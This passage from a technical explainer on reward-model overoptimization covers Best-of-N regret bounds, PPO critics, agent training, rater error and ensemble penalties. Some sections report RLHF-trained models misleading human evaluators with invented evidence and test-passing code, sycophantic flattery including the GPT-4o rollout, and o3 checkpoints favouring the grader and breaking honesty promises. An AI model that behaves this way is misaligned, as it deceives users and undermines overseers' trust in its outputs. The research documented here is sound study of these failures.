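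Best-of-N's decline comes from the proxy's failure to match the gold model on the responses that optimization selects. Compounding can't explain the decline, because best-of-N involves no Bellman backups and no training of the policy. Biased raters can't explain it either, because the gold model's scores define quality in this design.

The effect doesn't require a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when quality is measured by GPT-4-judged win rates. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) takes the rise and fall in quality as given and analyzes theoretically how the best KL budget depends on the number of comparisons.

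### Why Best-of-N gets worse

A reward model can be accurate on average and still fail when best-of-N sampling uses a large N. Suppose 10% of the reference policy's responses to a prompt have a true quality of 0.9 and the rest have a true quality of 0. The reward model scores every response correctly except for one in a thousand, which has a true quality of 0 but receives a score of 1. Best-of-N returns one of these misscored responses whenever its sample contains one.

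| N | Average true quality of the chosen response | Chance that it is a trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.58 | 1% |
| 44 | 0.85 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.81 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | nearly 100% |

Quality peaks at N = 44 and then collapses, while the average learned score of the chosen response keeps climbing toward 1.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out what limits any method in this position. They use two quantities to describe the problem. The first, ε², is the reward model's average squared error on responses from the reference policy. In the example, ε² is 0.001 × 1² = 0.001, so ε is about 0.03.

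The other is the coverage coefficient C, which measures how well the reference policy represents some better policy π* that one would like to match:

C = average of π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), over responses y that π* produces

If π* equals the reference policy, C is 1. A policy that returned only the good responses in the example, in their original proportions, would make each of them 10 times as likely, so its C would be 10. C would be 1,000 for a policy that returned only traps.

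The two quantities belong together because of a short calculation. To get the reward model's average error on a policy's responses, one can average over the reference policy's responses instead and weight each by the ratio π/π_ref. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

average error under π ≤ √(average of (π/π_ref)² under π_ref) · √(ε²) = √(C·ε²)

For the policy that returns only traps, this is √(1,000 × 0.001) = 1, which is exactly how much the reward model overrates them.

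Huang and colleagues proved that this penalty is unavoidable in general. For any algorithm and any value of C from 16 up to the largest possible one, there are cases in which the algorithm's regret, meaning how far its expected true reward falls short of that of π*, is at least

¼ · √(C·ε²)

With ε = 0.05 and C = 100, no algorithm can guarantee a regret below 0.125. This is a worst-case result, and a particular reward model may have its errors where they do little harm. The formula has no horizon term, and the learned function's error enters it only once. The upper bound for fitted Q-iteration, by contrast, grows with 1/(1 − γ)².

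Best-of-N often can't reach this limit. It makes any response at most N times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so its own C is at most N, and the reward model's average error on the chosen responses is at most √(N·ε²). For rewards between 0 and 1, leaving out constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues showed that its regret is at most

C/N + √(N·ε²)

The first term is the risk of never drawing a good response, which shrinks as N grows. The second is the loss from the reward model's errors, which grows with N. They balance when N is about (C/ε)^(2/3). In the example above, this gives 46, close to the true optimum of 44, although the match is partly luck because the formula leaves out constants.

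Even at the best N, the regret can be on the order of ε^(2/3) instead of ε. With ε = 0.001, that is 0.01 instead of 0.001. Huang and colleagues proved that in some problems no choice of N does better, and that in others the regret grows with √(N·ε²). The difficulty arises because N controls how widely the method searches and is also its only protection against errors. If there is a modest cap on how much more often π* gives any single response than the reference policy does, a well-chosen N brings the regret back to the order of ε, but finding that N for each prompt is hard in practice. Huang and colleagues' own algorithm separates the two roles with a chi-squared penalty and matches the lower bound up to a constant.

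They also tested several language models on grade-school math with the OASST reward model. As N grew, Best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell, while the learned score kept rising, as it did in the experiment by Yu and colleagues.

### How length returns through coverage

No backups compound errors across a long response, but length can still make the problem harder. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the ratio π/π_ref is a product of per-token ratios. If every token contributes an independent factor to C, then C is the product of those factors and can grow with length.

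Suppose the reference policy is split 50:50 between two options at each token and the new policy shifts this to 55:45. Each token then multiplies C by 0.55²/0.5 + 0.45²/0.5 = 1.01, so over 500 tokens C grows to 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. A shift to about 61:39 raises the factor to 1.05 and C to about 4 × 10¹⁰. With ε = 0.01, the bound √(C·ε²) on the reward model's average error is 0.12 in the first case and about 2,000 in the second, which is too large to guarantee anything about rewards on a scale from 0 to 1.

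In practice a policy rarely shifts the probability of every token because, as Ahmadian and colleagues point out, a pretrained model is nearly certain about most of them. If only 20 of the 500 tokens contribute a factor of 1.05, C is just 2.7. C depends on how many tokens have different probabilities under the two policies, and on how much those probabilities differ.

This problem differs from the compounding in Park and colleagues' combination-lock experiment, which occurred despite full coverage. In one-step RLHF, a longer response adds no such compounding error if coverage stays good.

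### The critic inside PPO

PPO does contain a critic. Its value function V predicts the final score from the prompt and the text so far. For each token t, PPO computes

δ_t = r_t + V_{t+1} − V_t

where r_t is the reward for that token, which is zero until the last one if we leave out the KL penalty. It then estimates the token's advantage, meaning how much better the token was than the policy's average choice:

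A_t = δ_t + λ·δ_{t+1} + λ²·δ_{t+2} + …

At λ = 1, the critic's later predictions cancel, leaving the final score minus V_t. The critic is then only a baseline and can't bias the average update. At lower values of λ, the later predictions no longer cancel, so the estimate again relies on bootstrapping.

Even then, PPO is much less prone to critic exploitation than an offline learner. It never searches for the token with the highest predicted value, as Q-learning does. It also trains on fresh responses scored by the reward model, so if the critic overrates the beginning of a response, the actual scores soon reveal the error. The agent that collected its own data in Fujimoto and colleagues' experiment had the same advantage. But PPO's critic predicts the reward model's score, so even a perfect critic would reproduce the reward model's errors.

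A bad critic can still push an update in the wrong direction. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A response has four tokens, and the first is a 50:50 choice between an option that leads to a reward of 0.55 and one that leads to 0.45. The critic correctly values the starting point at 0.5, but after the first token it values the better option at 0.35 and the worse one at 0.65. With λ = 0.8, the estimated advantage of the better option is −0.048 instead of +0.05, so training makes that option less likely.

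Raising λ to 0.95 would correct the sign here, giving an estimate of +0.021. But if the same misjudgment lasted through a 100-token response, the estimate would be about −0.15 even at λ = 0.95. Only λ = 1 is safe at any response length, which fits the λ experiment described above.

### Conversations

A chatbot's response affects what the user writes next, so a conversation is a sequence of decisions even if a single response is not. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) object in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that standard RLHF ignores this. If the reward model measures immediate reward, its scores should be summed over the conversation. Training on each response separately amounts to setting the discount factor to 0, which they call an "arbitrary assumption".

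Suppose a user makes a vague request. A guess gets a reward of 0.5 and ends the conversation. A clarifying question gets only 0.2, but it leads to an answer that gets 0.9. The guess has the higher return if the discount factor is 0, but if the discount factor is 1, the question returns 1.1 compared with 0.5 for the guess.

Knox and colleagues suggest another reading of what raters do. Perhaps people compare responses by how far each departs from the best possible course. The score would then estimate the optimal advantage

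A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

where Q* is the total reward from taking action a and acting perfectly afterward, and V* is the total from acting perfectly throughout. The best action always has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative one. In the example, the clarifying question gets 0 and the guess gets −0.6. A policy that picks the highest score at every turn is then optimal, whatever the discount factor. Bandit-style training would be correct after all, because the score already includes the later consequences.

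In an earlier experiment by members of the same team, this model fitted people's preferences better than one based on immediate reward. That is some support, but it doesn't establish that people who rate chatbots look several turns ahead. If they do, the reward model resembles a critic, since it estimates long-run value. It would still learn that value from people instead of from its own predictions, so its errors wouldn't compound. But the labels would include any mistakes raters made about the consequences.

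Adding up the scores over a conversation, an apparent fix, gives the policy a new way to exploit the reward model. Comparisons leave each prompt's scores undetermined up to an added constant. This is harmless in a one-step problem because the policy doesn't choose its prompts. In a conversation, however, each response helps determine the next prompt, so the policy can steer toward prompts with higher constants. If the best available reply always scores 0.1 instead of 0, the policy can raise its total score just by prolonging the conversation.

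Knox and colleagues analyze the same fault in simple navigation tasks, where its effect depends on whether the agent can collect reward by moving in a loop. In 90 small grid worlds, they shifted the learned scores so that the best action in every state scored 0. Maximizing the sum of the scores then gave the same results as picking the highest-scoring action at each step.

### Agents that take many turns

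The one-step description fits agents least well. An agent might search the web, read the results and search again over dozens of turns before answering, and its tools return text that it did not write and can't fully predict. Training can still treat the entire run as a single action, as GRPO (group relative policy optimization) does. GRPO runs the same task several times and gives every token in a run the same credit, based on how that run's reward compares with the others. This removes the need for a critic, but a useful search gets the same credit as a wasted one in the same run.

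A critic can tell the turns apart, at the price of its own errors. Ren and colleagues derived how much these errors can distort the advantage estimates. Let e_t be the critic's error at the start of turn t, never larger than ε_B in size, and number the turns from 0 to T. If PPO's formula runs over turns instead of tokens, the critic's contribution to the error in the advantage of turn t is, on average,

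−e_t + (1 − λ) · (e_{t+1} + λ·e_{t+2} + λ²·e_{t+3} + …)

The first term depends only on the situation before the agent acts, so it works like a baseline and doesn't affect the average update. The remaining terms add up to at most ε_B·(1 − λ^T). With T = 10, this bound is 0.40·ε_B at λ = 0.95, 0.89·ε_B at λ = 0.8 (the value Ren and colleagues used), and zero at λ = 1.

The distortion of a single advantage estimate never exceeds ε_B, however long the run, whereas in fitted Q-iteration the errors of successive rounds add up. The difference arises partly because Ren and colleagues trained their critic on the actual final reward of each run, so its errors did not feed back into its targets. A critic trained on its own predictions could have a much larger ε_B. In their guarantee for the whole policy update, the errors also add up over all the turns, multiplied by how far the policy moves.

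In their experiments, a critic often helped. On Automation Bench, where the agent could take up to 50 steps per task, PPO scored 11.67 and GRPO 4.33 with a 4-billion-parameter model, and 14.17 and 5.00 with a 30-billion-parameter model. The results on three search benchmarks were closer and mixed. With the smaller model, PPO led on one and GRPO on the other two. Each figure comes from a single training run. Still, PPO's large lead on Automation Bench is the opposite of what Ahmadian and colleagues found for single responses, which suggests that the case against the critic depends on the task being short.

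The bound also assumes that every run reaches its real end. If a crash cuts a run short, the usual practice is to replace the missing rewards with the critic's estimate for the last state. Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Darwin Mobile Agent* while training a model to operate smartphone apps. Assuming that an interrupted run would have earned no further reward is pessimistic but predictable, and it led to faster learning and a higher final success rate than using the critic's estimate.

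The same team found that a randomly initialized critic made the policy collapse almost immediately. Rewards in their tasks lay between 0 and 1, but the critic could predict values outside that range. Training the critic alone for the first 30 steps prevented the collapse, as did setting its initial prediction to 0.1.

These agents learned from judgments of whether they had completed a task, some of them made by a language model, rather than from a reward model fitted to human comparisons. The experiments therefore concern errors in the critic and provide little evidence about reward hacking. They also show a way to correct such errors that offline RL lacks, because an agent in training can go back and try again.

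*FOCUS* (Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) builds a method on this option. The method saves intermediate states of a run, estimates where more evidence would most reduce the critic's error, and runs the agent again from those points. The outcomes correct the value estimates for the current update and become training targets for the critic. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult search questions, a 9-billion-parameter model reached 55.4% accuracy, compared with 48.2% for GRPO with the same generation budget per step. With the critic alone and no extra runs, training was slower, especially early on.

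## Errors that more data removes and errors that it leaves

Running a task again can correct an agent's critic, but collecting more comparisons corrects a reward model only to the extent that raters prefer the better response.

### Two parts of a reward model's error

Let r̂ be the score that the fitted reward model gives a response, r∞ the score it would give after training on unlimited comparisons of all responses by the same kind of raters, and r* the score that reflects what the developers want. Then

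r̂ − r* = (r̂ − r∞) + (r∞ − r*)

A reward model's error combines estimation error, which shrinks as developers collect more data with good coverage, and rater error, which stays the same size however many comparisons they collect. Only differences between responses to the same prompt matter, so suppose that a correct answer should score 1 point above a flattering one. A model trained on unlimited comparisons would score the flattering answer 0.4 points higher, and the fitted model scores it 0.7 points higher. The fitted model is off by 1.7 points, of which more data can remove only 0.3.

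In offline RL, by contrast, the dataset normally records the true reward, so records of the double dose would correct a critic that overrates it. However, Park and colleagues showed that better coverage can't always correct the errors that a long horizon causes.

This difference comes from the source of the reward, and a critic trained on wrong rewards has the same problem as a reward model. Suppose the hospital had recorded patients' satisfaction at discharge instead of how healthy they became. With unlimited records, the critic would predict satisfaction perfectly, and the policy would prescribe whatever pleased patients most. Conversely, using a program to check a language model's answers eliminates rater error, though the program may have its own faults.

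### A small majority for flattery

Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and the language model can either flatter the user by agreeing or give the correct answer. Raters prefer the flattering response 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this corresponds to a reward gap in favor of flattery of

log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405

Here, more data only makes the wrong ranking more certain, because a reward model trained on few comparisons may still rank the two responses correctly by luck. Most choices favor the correct response in about 17% of samples of 10 comparisons, in less than 2% of samples of 100, and in practically no samples of 1,000.

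Optimization then amplifies the majority preference. The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of flattery by exp(0.405/β), or 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. If the reference policy flattered 20% of the time, its odds were 1 to 4. At β = 0.2, optimization multiplies them by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, so the new policy flatters about 65% of the time. That is more often than the raters chose flattery, even with unlimited data and no estimation error.

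The table shows how often the optimal policy flatters, starting from 20%, for different majorities and KL coefficients.

| Raters choose flattery | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% of the time | 21% | 21% | 23% | 27% |
| 55% of the time | 23% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 60% of the time | 27% | 36% | 65% | 94% |

Best-of-N uses only the ranking of responses, so the size of the majority that prefers flattery doesn't affect its choice. If every flattering response scores even slightly above every correct one, Best-of-N returns a correct answer only when all N draws are correct. With N = 10 and an 80% chance that each draw is correct, the probability of this is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, whether raters choose flattery 51% or 99% of the time.

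### From raters' choices to the policy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens in general. By sycophancy they mean agreeing with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. They removed estimation error from the problem by assuming infinite data: the reward model knows exactly how often raters prefer any response to any other, and it can assign any scores it needs to match those frequencies. (Their β is the inverse of the KL coefficient, so the β = 0.2 of the example would be 5 in their notation. The formulas below are converted.)

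Let A be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects the user. Optimization changes the rate of agreement by

Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z

where the covariance is taken over the reference policy's responses and Z is the normalizing constant of the optimal policy. Agreement becomes more common exactly when it goes together with a high exponentiated reward. The same change can be written as

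p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the reference policy's rate of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over agreeing and correcting responses. In the flattery example, this is 0.2 × 0.8 × (7.59 − 1) / 2.32, or about 0.45, which accounts for the rise from 20% to about 65%.

The factor p(1 − p) is small for a model that hardly ever agrees with a false belief, so there is little sycophancy to amplify. If the reference policy had agreed with false beliefs in only one response in a thousand, the same reward gap would have raised that rate to less than 1%.

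Weak optimization shifts probability toward the group of responses with the higher average reward, but strong optimization can shift it toward a group with a lower average and a few high scores. Suppose half of the reference policy's responses agree with the user and score 1. The other half correct the user, and one in ten of these scores 5 while the rest score 0. Agreement has the higher average reward, 1 compared with 0.5. Under weak optimization (β = 10), its share of responses rises from 50% to 51%. Under strong optimization (β = 1), its share falls to 15% because the few corrections that score 5 receive most of the probability.

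To trace the reward gap back to the raters, Shapira and colleagues defined a mixed-pair bias statistic. Take every pair that consists of one agreeing response y₁ and one correcting response y₀, weighted by how often the reference policy produces them, and average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one:

B = average of log[ P(y₁ preferred to y₀) / P(y₀ preferred to y₁) ]

If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' choices, B equals the average reward gap between agreement and correction, so a positive B means weak optimization increases sycophancy. In the flattery example, B is 0.405.

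The share of comparisons that agreement wins doesn't determine the sign of B. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they lose 99% of the time. Agreement still wins 54% of all comparisons, but the heavy losses outweigh the narrow wins, so B is about −0.09 and the reward model would give corrections the higher reward on average.

Real choices may not fit the Bradley-Terry formula. For example, raters can choose the first response over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, and no set of scores reproduces such a circle. Shapira and colleagues built a case of this kind with four responses, in which B is 0.32 but the best-fitting reward model has a gap of −0.07. They proved that a positive B still guarantees a positive gap if B is large enough compared with the average misfit. Unlimited comparisons don't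 remove this misfit either, so r∞ − r* can contain an error that comes from the formula instead of the raters.

### Reward models and mistaken users

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement, using factual questions with known answers. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer but admitted being unsure, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, the team sampled 64 responses from a language model instructed to support the user and 64 from the same model instructed to be accurate. Public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters then scored all 128.

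On roughly 30–40% of prompts, responses that agreed with the user scored higher on average. This share was slightly larger when the user challenged the model's answer. It was similar for all three reward models, so a larger reward model did not reduce it.

To check whether these gaps predict behavior, they split the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran Best-of-N with a different language model. Sycophancy increased with N on prompts where the reward model favored agreement and decreased on the others. The same language model also became more sycophantic after PPO training.

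These tests support the link between reward gap and behavior better than the link between raters and reward gap. The reward models learned from finite data, so some of their preference for agreement may be estimation error. The two sets of responses also came from different instructions, and the reward models may partly have preferred the first set for its encouraging style. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and did not control for length or tone.

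### A penalty on agreement

Their proposed remedy leaves the raters alone and changes the reward. On prompts where the user is wrong, it subtracts a penalty λ from the score of every response that agrees:

λ = β · log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative

In the flattery example, λ is 0.405, which exactly cancels the gap and returns flattery to 20%. Shapira and colleagues proved that, among all policies no more sycophantic than the reference policy, this correction yields the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary RLHF produces, so it keeps as much as possible of what RLHF taught the model. The correction does not reduce the 20% flattery rate that the model had before RLHF.

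The penalty requires a reliable agreement detector. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and a response can endorse the belief just by selecting which facts to mention. If the detector misses such cases, the policy can learn to agree in ways that escape the penalty. The formula also applies only when the user's belief is false, so training requires a way to identify false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction, although they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under Best-of-N.

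### When people approve wrong answers

Showing a policy's responses to new raters can reveal which kind of error the policy has exploited. If the raters reject responses that the reward model scored highly, the model predicted raters' preferences incorrectly. If they approve incorrect responses, the raters are mistaken too.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used the same three levels as the decomposition above: what the developers want, what human evaluators approve, and the score used in training. The two tasks were answering questions about a long passage, with an argument for each answer, and writing programs. Both tasks had known correct results, so they could measure approval and correctness separately.

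RLHF made the models more convincing but barely more correct. Human approval rose by 9.4 percentage points on the reading task, with a reward model trained on ordinary chatbot comparisons, and by 14.3 points on the programming task. Evaluators also misjudged programs more often, 45.7% of the time after RLHF compared with 31.3% before. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on the reading task, when the reward model had been trained for that task, and by 18.3 points on the programming task.

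Wen and colleagues reported that the models did this on the reading task by cherry-picking or inventing evidence for wrong answers. In programming, the models wrote less readable code that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to write but failed harder cases.

Time pressure probably contributed to the result, since evaluators had 3 minutes for a question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens and 10 minutes for a program. The models were also small by current standards, with 7 billion parameters, and the programming reward simulated people by checking whether a program passed the two easiest tests, rather than being learned from them. Still, real people accepted more of the wrong outputs in every setting, so a reward model that predicted these people perfectly would have rewarded the same mistakes.

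OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar failure that reached the public. An update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the rollout on April 25, 2025, and began to reverse it on April 28.

The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can favor agreeable responses. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account shows how much the thumbs signal contributed to the change.

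The checks before release failed for a related reason. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, and the standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and decided to launch because users had reacted well. A trial that measures what users like can't reveal that they like the wrong thing, and a larger trial would have produced the same result with more confidence.

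Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rater error is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, because that person may hold a misconception expressed in the prompt. Thumbs-up data have this problem because users rate responses to their own prompts. The GPT-4o case fits the conjecture, but a proper test would compare prompt writers' ratings with other people's ratings on the same prompts.

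### Errors the raters did not make

Some biases in reward models have little to do with what people prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models with human judges. The researchers rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness) while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority counted as the human choice.

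The four reward models in the study disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness, about as often as random choices would. These errors are therefore departures from the raters' preferences. On list formatting, the models and people disagreed on only about 15% of pairs, so the models mostly reproduced a human preference. Sycophancy falls in between, because the models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but often on different pairs.

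The training data suggest how a reward model can learn to give jargon more weight than people do. When only one of two responses contained jargon, the original raters chose that response 54.4% of the time. They may have chosen it for other qualities that tend to accompany technical language, such as detail, but the reward model was trained only on their choices, not their reasons. Pairs that differ only in jargon can separate the effect of jargon from the effects of those other qualities.

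Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the models further on such pairs, labeling the exaggerated version as worse. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated versions fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. This suggests that part of the error is estimation error, which the right data can reduce. But the team supplied the labels itself, so the experiment doesn't show that more ordinary comparisons would have helped.

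The study also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. They chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. On this evidence, a model used as a rater can favor sycophancy more than the people it replaces. Shapira and colleagues, however, see their analysis as a reason to use feedback from explicit rules or other models, because these need not inherit human biases.

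In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five reward models, including the top-ranked model on a standard benchmark. They used questions with known answers and collected no human judgments, so their results show the models' errors but usually not whether those errors came from the human raters. When a correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

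The length results are easier to attribute. An older reward model had the familiar bias toward long answers. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove that bias, sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Raters' preference for long answers can't explain a penalty on length, so the likely source is the developers' own correction.

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which the reward model scored the right answer highest when the user made no suggestion. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the models favored it in 24–63% of cases. These errors came from the user's suggestion rather than from a lack of the information needed to rank the answers correctly.

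The team tried to remove each bias by finding a direction in the model's internal activations that tracked the unwanted feature and subtracting it. This reduced the biases about length and expressed uncertainty with little loss of overall accuracy. It failed for sycophancy because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other losses. One model agreed with 99.6% of correct suggestions and 58% of incorrect ones. Users are often right, so their opinion is a useful clue, and the model has to learn when to ignore it.

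### Which rater effects average out

Raters also make random mistakes, which average out with more data. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) distinguish this noise from lasting bias by considering how a rater's condition during the work, such as stress after reading distressing material, might affect choices. If these effects are independent and push in no particular direction, they cancel out as labels accumulate, but if strain is common and strained raters consistently lean one way, more labels don't remove the bias.

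A mixture of raters can produce the flattery example. Suppose rested raters choose the flattering response 45% of the time and strained raters choose it 70% of the time. If strained raters supply 60% of the labels, the overall rate is 0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 70% = 60%. Ten times as many labels from the same workforce would still give 60%. Reducing the strained share to 20% would lower the rate to 50% and eliminate the reward gap.

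Shared conditions also give raters errors in common, which make each additional label less informative. If every pair of labels has a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 labels estimate an average about as precisely as 99 independent ones. A developer who counts labels would then greatly overestimate how much information the labels provide. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer their account as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. They have not measured such effects, and they note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderators, not from people who compare chatbot responses.

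There is direct evidence that inconsistent ratings are more than noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters often have no settled opinion and make one up on the spot, as survey researchers have found for decades. They removed the least consistent raters from existing feedback datasets. This reversed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If those raters had only added random noise, removing them should have left the averages roughly unchanged.

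Filtering labels for consistency doesn't guarantee that the remaining ones are right. One rater may take "helpful" to mean "informative" and another may take it to mean "emotionally supportive". Both can be consistent, but at least one is measuring something other than what the developer meant. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks can't detect this. The developer would need to find out how raters understand the question, and perhaps ask a different one.

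### Policies that side with the grader

In the cases described so far, the policy learns the raters' errors separately for each kind of response. A capable language model might also learn a more general strategy, which is to work out what its grader will reward and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader and a model that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

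The team separated the two by changing what models believe about their grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that described the grader as rewarding one style of Python code and users as preferring another. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Neither style is better, so a difference between the copies shows whose preference the model follows. When the team tested the method on models trained to please a particular party, it identified the right party.

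Højmark and colleagues then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. Behavior changed comparatively little over the run when the documents described a conflict that did not involve the grader.

In another test, the model faced a moral choice because it had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. In the documents for one copy of the model, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the documents for the other copy, these preferences were swapped.

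| Version of o3 | Broken promises if the grader rewards completion | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards completion multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late version. When both believed that the grader rewards honesty, the late version was more honest, so a test with such a grader would have made it look better.

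This experiment concerns automated graders of code, not reward models fitted to human comparisons, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested. If the tendency carries over to RLHF, a policy that has learned to predict its raters could exploit their mistakes in situations that never came up in training. Adding comparisons on which the raters are right would not discourage this exploitation, because in those cases following the raters earns the same reward as doing what the developers want.

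Training on flawed rewards may also strengthen a model's tendency to shift its behavior toward the grader's supposed preference. Højmark and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, with a version trained to cheat on tests for reward. The average shift was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the version trained to cheat.

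## What an uncertainty penalty can detect

Researchers in both offline RL and RLHF lower a score according to how much the members of an ensemble disagree about it. This penalty can only detect errors that differ between members.

### Ensembles of critics

Offline RL needs ensembles partly because the maximum in the Bellman backup favors overrated actions. A common remedy is to train two critics and put the lower of their estimates into the target. SAC-N, a method from 2021, extends this to N critics:

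y = r + γ · min Q_i(s′, a′), with the minimum taken over the critics i

Here a′ is an action from the current policy, and the formula leaves out a term that encourages varied actions. If the critics' estimates for an action are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, their minimum averages

μ − c_N · σ

where c_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws: 0.56 for two critics and 1.54 for ten. As *UNIQ* (2026) points out, more critics therefore mean more pessimism.

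In the medical example, suppose the critics' estimates for the undocumented double dose average 9 with a standard deviation of 3, while their estimates for the normal dose are all 5. The lower of two estimates for the double dose averages 7.3, so the double dose still looks better. The lowest of ten averages 4.4, which makes the normal dose look better.

SAC-N often needs a large ensemble to work reliably, according to *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A variant called EDAC addresses this with a training term that discourages the critics' estimates from rising and falling together as the action changes. This makes the critics more likely to disagree about actions outside the data.

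*Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the need for an ensemble is closely tied to the maximum in the Bellman backup. Two strong offline methods did worse on a maze task and a manipulation task when they had one critic instead of two. The paper's method replaces the maximum with a set of constraints and needs only one critic. Reward models are trained without a Bellman backup, so in RLHF an ensemble only has to protect against the policy's search for high scores.

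### Ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine the scores R₁, …, R_k of several reward models:

- the mean
- the minimum, which they call worst-case optimization
- the mean minus κ times the variance, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimization

Suppose five reward models all give response A a score of 2. Four of them give response B a score of 4, and the fifth gives it −1. B has the higher mean, 3 compared with 2, but its minimum is only −1. Its variance is 4, so subtracting κ = 0.5 times the variance from the mean gives a penalized score of 1. A's minimum and penalized score are both 2, so A ranks above B under either conservative rule.

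Taking the minimum of several reward models' scores only makes sense if the models use the same scale. Training on comparisons doesn't ensure this, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores leaves its preferences unchanged. A model that happened to add 10 to every score would never supply the minimum. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) dealt with this by adding a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero. Critics don't have this problem because their training data contain actual rewards.

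### One formula for the three rules

Hahami and colleagues derived all three rules from one principle. Instead of a single score, they give each response a probability distribution p over possible rewards, such as the spread of an ensemble's scores. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a worse distribution Q but pays for the change. The response's effective reward is the lowest value that the adversary can reach:

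minimum over Q of: (average reward under Q) + β · KL(Q ‖ p)

The solution resembles the one for the optimal RLHF policy. The adversary multiplies the probability of each reward r by exp(−r/β) and rescales, which shifts weight toward low rewards. Substituting this back gives

effective reward = −β · log E[exp(−r/β)]

where E is the average over p. With a very large β, changing the distribution costs too much and the result is the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary puts all its weight on the lowest score, which gives the minimum. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the result is exactly

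μ − σ²/(2β)

This is the variance rule with κ = 1/(2β). Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's β equal to the KL coefficient for simplicity, although the two could differ. With this choice, lowering β gives the policy more freedom and also increases the penalty. For σ = 0.5, the penalty is 0.125 at β = 1 and 1.25 at β = 0.1.

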